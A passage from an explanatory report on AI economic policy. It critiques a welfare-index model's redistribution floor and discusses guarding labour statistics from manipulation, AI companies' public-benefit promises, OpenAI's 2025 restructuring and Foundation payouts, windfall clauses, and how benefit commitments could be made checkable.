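Kandasamy wants governments to choose AI policies that maximise welfare within certain limits. The measure of welfare is the index that multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability. The limits are a cap on the weekly hours of work that AI takes over, a minimum level of employment, and a minimum level of redistribution, defined as the share of freed hours that people gain for family and rest. Kandasamy suggests adding these limits to the European Union's AI Act. A company whose plans would push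 the national index too low would then face extra oversight.

The redistribution floor is the lowest level at which any automation improves the index. Kandasamy's formula for it simplifies to

floor = *κδ* / (*κδ* + *φ*(1 − *G*))

Here, with the paper's values in parentheses, *φ* is the gain in output per person from full automation (0.066), *G* is the Gini index (0.41 for the United States), *δ* is the extent to which owners capture the gains (0.6), and *κ* is how strongly this raises inequality (0.02). These values give a floor of 0.24, but Kandasamy reports about 0.42.

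The productivity figure is also doubtful. Kandasamy takes it from an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.66% over a decade. As a decimal, 0.66% is 0.0066, but the model uses 0.066. With the smaller number, the US floor rises to 0.76. In the economy modelled on Canada, the floor would be 0.74 and redistribution is only 0.70, so correcting the decimal point could rule out any automation there.

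The derivation also wrongly leaves out the wellbeing score. Kandasamy argues that this score cannot affect the floor because it equals 1 before any automation. But whether the first hour of automation helps depends on how fast each score changes, and wellbeing changes quickly as people gain free time. If wellbeing is included and the freed time is split equally between family and rest, the US floor is about 0.20 with the larger productivity figure and 0.22 with the smaller one. Kandasamy puts actual US redistribution at 0.10, so the United States would fail every version of the test.

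The level of automation that scores best on the index is more worrying than the arithmetic. In the model of Canada, welfare is highest when AI takes over 20 of the 40 hours in a working week. By the model's equations, pay would then be 72% of its original level, below the living-wage floor of 85% that Kandasamy assumes. The index still goes up because the extra free time outweighs the lost pay. In the simulation described earlier, the agents automated even more under US settings, usually 30 to 40 hours. Keeping pay at or above 85% would limit automation to about 11 hours.

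Enforcing the redistribution floor separately, as Kandasamy proposes, would not protect pay, because the Canadian example already meets that floor by Kandasamy's calculation. A government that cares about low pay should therefore set a floor for pay itself. It could then choose the policy it judged best among those that kept, say, the poorest fifth's disposable income from falling.

Applying a national limit to individual companies would be harder. Thousands of firms contribute to the total hours automated, and no official statistic records each firm's share. Kandasamy would estimate redistribution from spending on labour-market programmes and from collective bargaining, but neither shows what people do with the hours freed. As a more modest condition, governments could already require large AI companies to give statistical offices data on who uses their systems and for what. This would improve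 the measures without making a licence depend on them.

### Protecting the numbers

Once money depends on a statistic, people have a reason to distort it. A government can lower unemployment on paper by moving people onto training schemes or disability benefits. Labour underutilisation is somewhat harder to manipulate, because it also counts people who want a job but are not looking for one. Under livelihood insurance, employers and workers could gain by changing job titles. Tax records of workers' earnings are a useful check, because understating pay to the tax authority is a crime.

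Employers might also cut pay more readily if they knew the government would replace part of the lost pay. US unemployment insurance charges higher contributions to firms whose former staff claim more, and a new programme could discourage pay cuts in the same way.

Revisions to statistics can cause trouble even when everyone is honest. In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a total of 258,000. A trigger based on the original estimates might have stayed off when it should have been on. The law could base payments on the first published figure, apply later revisions only to future months, and never require anyone to pay money back. It could also use an indicator that is revised less. The US unemployment survey, which also supplies the data for underutilisation, usually has much smaller revisions than the count of jobs on company payrolls.

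President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau on the day it published those revisions. Political pressure went further in Argentina. From 2007 its government replaced staff at the national statistics office, which then published inflation rates far below independent estimates. Payments on some government bonds rose with official inflation, so the low figures also saved the government money. An AI trigger would create a similar temptation for any government that wanted to avoid paying.

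Legislators can protect statisticians with fixed terms, dismissal only for misconduct, and publication dates set a year in advance. They can also let outside researchers recalculate the indicator from the original survey answers, which makes tampering easier to detect. Adjusting payments gradually as the indicator changes makes tampering less rewarding. If a rule paid everyone $600 a month above the threshold and nothing below it, lowering the indicator by a tenth of a point could save the government the whole sum. Under the sample trigger, once payments had started, the same reduction would change the payment to the worker in the example by $40.

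## What have AI companies promised, and how could the promises be checked?

AI companies have made promises about who will gain from AI. They usually say that everyone will benefit but don't say how to measure the benefit, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes three similar promises that differ in legal force. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI's charter describes the company's "primary fiduciary duty" as a duty to humanity. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

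| Promise | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's mission | Nobody in practice, since it is a statement on a website | Nobody in practice |
| Anthropic's public-benefit purpose | Anthropic's directors, who must balance it against other interests | Large enough shareholders |
| OpenAI's mission, for the company | The company's directors, who must also balance it, except on safety and security | Large enough shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation and, for some terms, California's attorney general |
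| OpenAI's mission, for the Foundation | The Foundation's directors | State attorneys general |

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. Ebrahim (2026) points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about them. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, the law requires these companies to report only every two years, and only to shareholders. Shareholders can sue over how the board weighs those interests if they own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares if it is listed. Members of the public can't sue, even though the companies are supposed to benefit them.

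A company can also give up this legal form, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised into a company, OpenAI Group, and a nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let this go ahead on conditions. Several terms of the agreement signed with the California Attorney General (2025) bear on who benefits:

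- The company and the Foundation have the same mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission.
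- A San Francisco court settles any disputes between the attorney general and OpenAI.

The rule for safety decisions doesn't cover prices or free access, so directors can weigh those against profit. The agreement also doesn't define "benefit" or specify an indicator for it. Taken literally, the mission would fail if one person in eight billion ended up worse off. On a looser reading, it would succeed if total gains exceeded total losses, so OpenAI could report progress even if most people ended up worse off.

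*Not For Private Gain*, a campaign by two advocacy groups, checks OpenAI's compliance term by term. In September 2026, it found that OpenAI had not yet published a report on its mission, although the first was due soon (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The campaign lists eight topics that the report should cover, all about safety and the Foundation's control of the company. In an appendix, it also asks OpenAI to justify the Foundation's spending. It does not ask OpenAI to show who has gained from its products.

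The Foundation is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but its directors would largely be judging their own work. According to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

### The Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* values the stake and warrant together at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025% of that sum, though it had owned the stake for only two months.

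The OpenAI Foundation's larger promises are vague about timing. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, but gave no date for spending it (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). In March 2026, he said that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years. By August, the Foundation described itself as "well on our way" to the first billion.

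Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so $1 billion is about 0.5% of it. US law requires private foundations, which face stricter rules, to pay out about 5% a year, which would be $10 billion. The Foundation has some reason to pay out less, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly and selling them gives up later growth. But a grant made in 2040 would come too late to help a translator who loses work in 2027.

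The March plan included jobs and the economic impact of AI, but the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes now cover life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. However, in June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft apparently paid for their part in RAISE US from company funds. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid too, the Foundation's grant saved the business money without adding anything for workers.

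Owning shares in OpenAI also gives the Foundation an awkward incentive, because halving the price of a subscription would benefit users but might lower the value of the shares. The Foundation's wealth therefore reflects how much value OpenAI has kept, not how much it has passed on to users.

Anthropic has no comparable foundation. Its Economic Futures Program, launched in 2025, funds outside research on AI's economic effects, and its Economic Index publishes data on how people use Claude. Both help outsiders find out who gains, but neither commits Anthropic to a result. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could become a very large sum, but the pledge is personal and does not oblige the company to pay anything.

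### Why user numbers are not enough

OpenAI (2026) cites its user base as evidence that its technology reaches people broadly. According to the company, women and men use its products in equal numbers, and no rival platform has as many users in either age group, under 30 or over 30. It also reports that users who earn less than $100,000 outnumber those who earn more.

The claim about age shows only that OpenAI has a lot of users. The claim about income is less informative than it sounds, because most workers earn less than $100,000, even in the United States. Suppose 80% of a country's workers earn less than that and make up 51% of users. OpenAI's claim would be true, but the other 20% would make up 49% of users, so a high earner would be nearly four times as likely as a low earner to use the service.

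A more useful statistic would be the share of people in each income group who use the service, reported separately for the free and paid versions. It would still measure access rather than benefit. Suppose a country has 20 million low-income adults, and 8 million of them use an AI service that is worth $120 a year to each of them, after subtracting what they pay for it. The group gains $960 million a year. If AI also lowers pay in the group by an average of $100 a year, the group loses $2 billion. The company could truthfully report that 40% of low-income adults use its service, even though AI has left them about $1 billion a year worse off as a group.

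### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. The threshold is a percentage of world output, so it rises as the economy grows. A company might sign because the commitment earns goodwill now and costs nothing unless its profits reach the threshold.

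The rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band. Here is an invented schedule, assuming world output of $120 trillion a year:

| Annual profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | $120 billion to $600 billion | 5% |
| 0.5% to 2% | $600 billion to $2.4 trillion | 20% |
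| Above 2% | Above $2.4 trillion | 40% |

A company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe $104 billion (5% of $480 billion plus 20% of $400 billion), or about 10% of its profit. At $3 trillion it would owe $624 billion, or about 21%. OpenAI would owe nothing today. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, which is below the first threshold even before subtracting costs.

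The schedule gives companies an incentive to split up. One company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe $104 billion, while two companies with profits of $500 billion each would owe $38 billion between them. The contract would therefore have to cover subsidiaries and successors. A company could also lower its profit by spending more on research or on its own staff.

Deciding who should receive the money matters as much as collecting it. If $104 billion were divided equally among 8.3 billion people, each would get about $12.50. That is 1.6% of income for someone living on $800 a year and 0.03% for someone on $40,000. If it all went to the poorest tenth, each person would get about $125.

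An auditor could check the payment against the company's accounts, but finding out what it achieved requires a comparison. If a fund gave people cash, it could choose by lottery which districts received it first, then compare incomes, health and employment with those in the districts still waiting. Research grants are harder to evaluate this way, because a new medicine may take fifteen years to arrive and evaluators can't observe what would have happened without it.

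### What happened to the idea

No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with the Foundation's stake.

Which arrangement gives the nonprofit more depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have limited investors and staff to $2 trillion in total, leaving aside the warrant and any new shares.

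| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the stake is better for the nonprofit up to a value of about $2.7 trillion, and it provides money sooner. The caps are much better in the extreme case, which the windfall clause was meant for. The warrant would make up some of the difference, but outsiders can't calculate how much because, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out, OpenAI had not published the number of shares the warrant covers.

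The promise has also become more expensive to make. In 2020 a profit of 0.1% of world output was far beyond any AI start-up, so signing would have cost almost nothing. Investors now value these companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because they are paying for the chance of a windfall, and they would want compensation for giving some of it up. Interest has shifted towards public ownership, including the wealth fund that OpenAI has proposed to governments.

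### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), write that they want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". They also write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". A personal AGI is at least something a company could deliver. The second goal is only to provide an opportunity, and whether it is met depends on what "meaningful" means.

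Here is how a company could make the second one checkable for a single country. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the poorest fifth of US households, including those who don't use the service |
| Indicator | The average yearly value of the company's services to them, minus what they pay, as a share of disposable income |
| Baseline | 0.5%, from a survey in 2027 |
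| Target | 1.5% |
| Date | A survey in late 2029, with results by March 2030 |
| Auditor | A university team that the company pays in advance and cannot dismiss |
| Data released | The questionnaire, anonymised answers, and use of each version of the service by income group |
| Consequence | $150 million to an independent fund for the same households, for every 0.1 points below target |

For someone with a disposable income of $16,000, the target amounts to $240 a year. The survey could offer people money to give up the service, as the GDP-B studies do, preferably with real payments. The survey would need several thousand people in this income group alone. Including non-users stops the company from meeting the target by serving a few enthusiasts well and counting only them.

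If the survey found 1.1%, the company would owe 4 × $150 million = $600 million. The payment has to be large enough that missing the target costs the company more than reaching it. If reaching the target would cost $500 million in free service, and the payment were only $50 million for every 0.1 points, the company would owe $200 million and save money by missing the target.

Like the GDP-B studies, this survey could count people as winners even if AI has harmed them, so it should also include questions about pay and work, and be repeated with the same people in 2029.

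OpenAI could make such a commitment without a new law by including it in the yearly report it must already produce. It could make the commitment enforceable by adding the terms to its agreement with California, which already provides for a court to settle disputes. Anthropic could write an outside standard for measuring public benefit into its certificate of incorporation, as Delaware law allows.

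### What a company can fairly promise

A company controls its prices, the limits on its free service, the languages it supports, what it gives away and what data it releases. It can promise results in all of these areas and should pay if it fails to deliver them. The value that poor households get from its services depends partly on other things, such as a decent internet connection, but the company's choices have a large effect.

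National outcomes depend on much more than one company's actions, including what its competitors do. If a company promised that median disposable income would rise by 5% in three years, income could miss that target because of an oil shock, or reach it because of a tax cut, without any help from AI. The company would be claiming credit in good years and would very likely blame the economy in bad ones. It makes more sense for companies to supply data on use, prices and profits so that statistical offices can study national outcomes.

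Promises about giving are only partly within a company's control. A company decides how much it gives and to whom, but it doesn't control whether a medicine it funds works or who can afford it. The OpenAI Foundation could commit to a yearly payout and to low prices for any treatment its grants help develop, without guaranteeing a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

### Who should choose the measure?

One objection is that companies would choose measures that make them look good. Suppose a company tracks ten indicators that move independently, and each has an even chance of improving whatever the company does. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one will improve, and the company can report that one. If the company had to choose one indicator in advance, that indicator would have only a 50% chance of improving.

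Outsiders can choose the indicators instead. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models already does this for openness, scoring AI companies on a list of items that the companies did not write. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data, even though the company had published a general description of where the data came from. These scores cover only disclosure, but a similar group could choose measures of benefit before anyone had seen the results.

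It matters who appoints the panel. OpenAI convened a commission in 2025 to recommend how its nonprofit should use its money. The company describes the findings as independent, and the recommendations led to a $50 million fund for community organisations, but OpenAI's board decided what to do with the advice. A statistical office or a court-approved trustee would be harder for a company to ignore.

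A deeper objection is that companies have no authority to decide who should gain. Nobody elected them, and a commitment to the poorest fifth of Americans leaves out billions of poorer people elsewhere. This is a good reason not to let a company choose the population and weights, but a weaker reason to have no commitment, because companies already affect who gains when they set prices or decide where to launch products. An outside panel could publish results for several levels of inequality aversion, so that the company would not have to choose one.

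Companies might also promise less if their promises were enforceable. There is some evidence of this in safety. OpenAI has a voluntary policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a separate policy to comply with California's AI safety law, under which it can face penalties for breaking that policy. Not For Private Gain considers the second policy narrower and weaker. For example, the voluntary policy commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the enforceable one says it "may" ask for outside input.

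Benefit commitments would probably shrink in the same way if each company wrote its own. A company that made a costly commitment would also be at a disadvantage to rivals that made none. Governments could reduce both problems by requiring every large AI company to report on the same indicators, while letting them compete over the targets.
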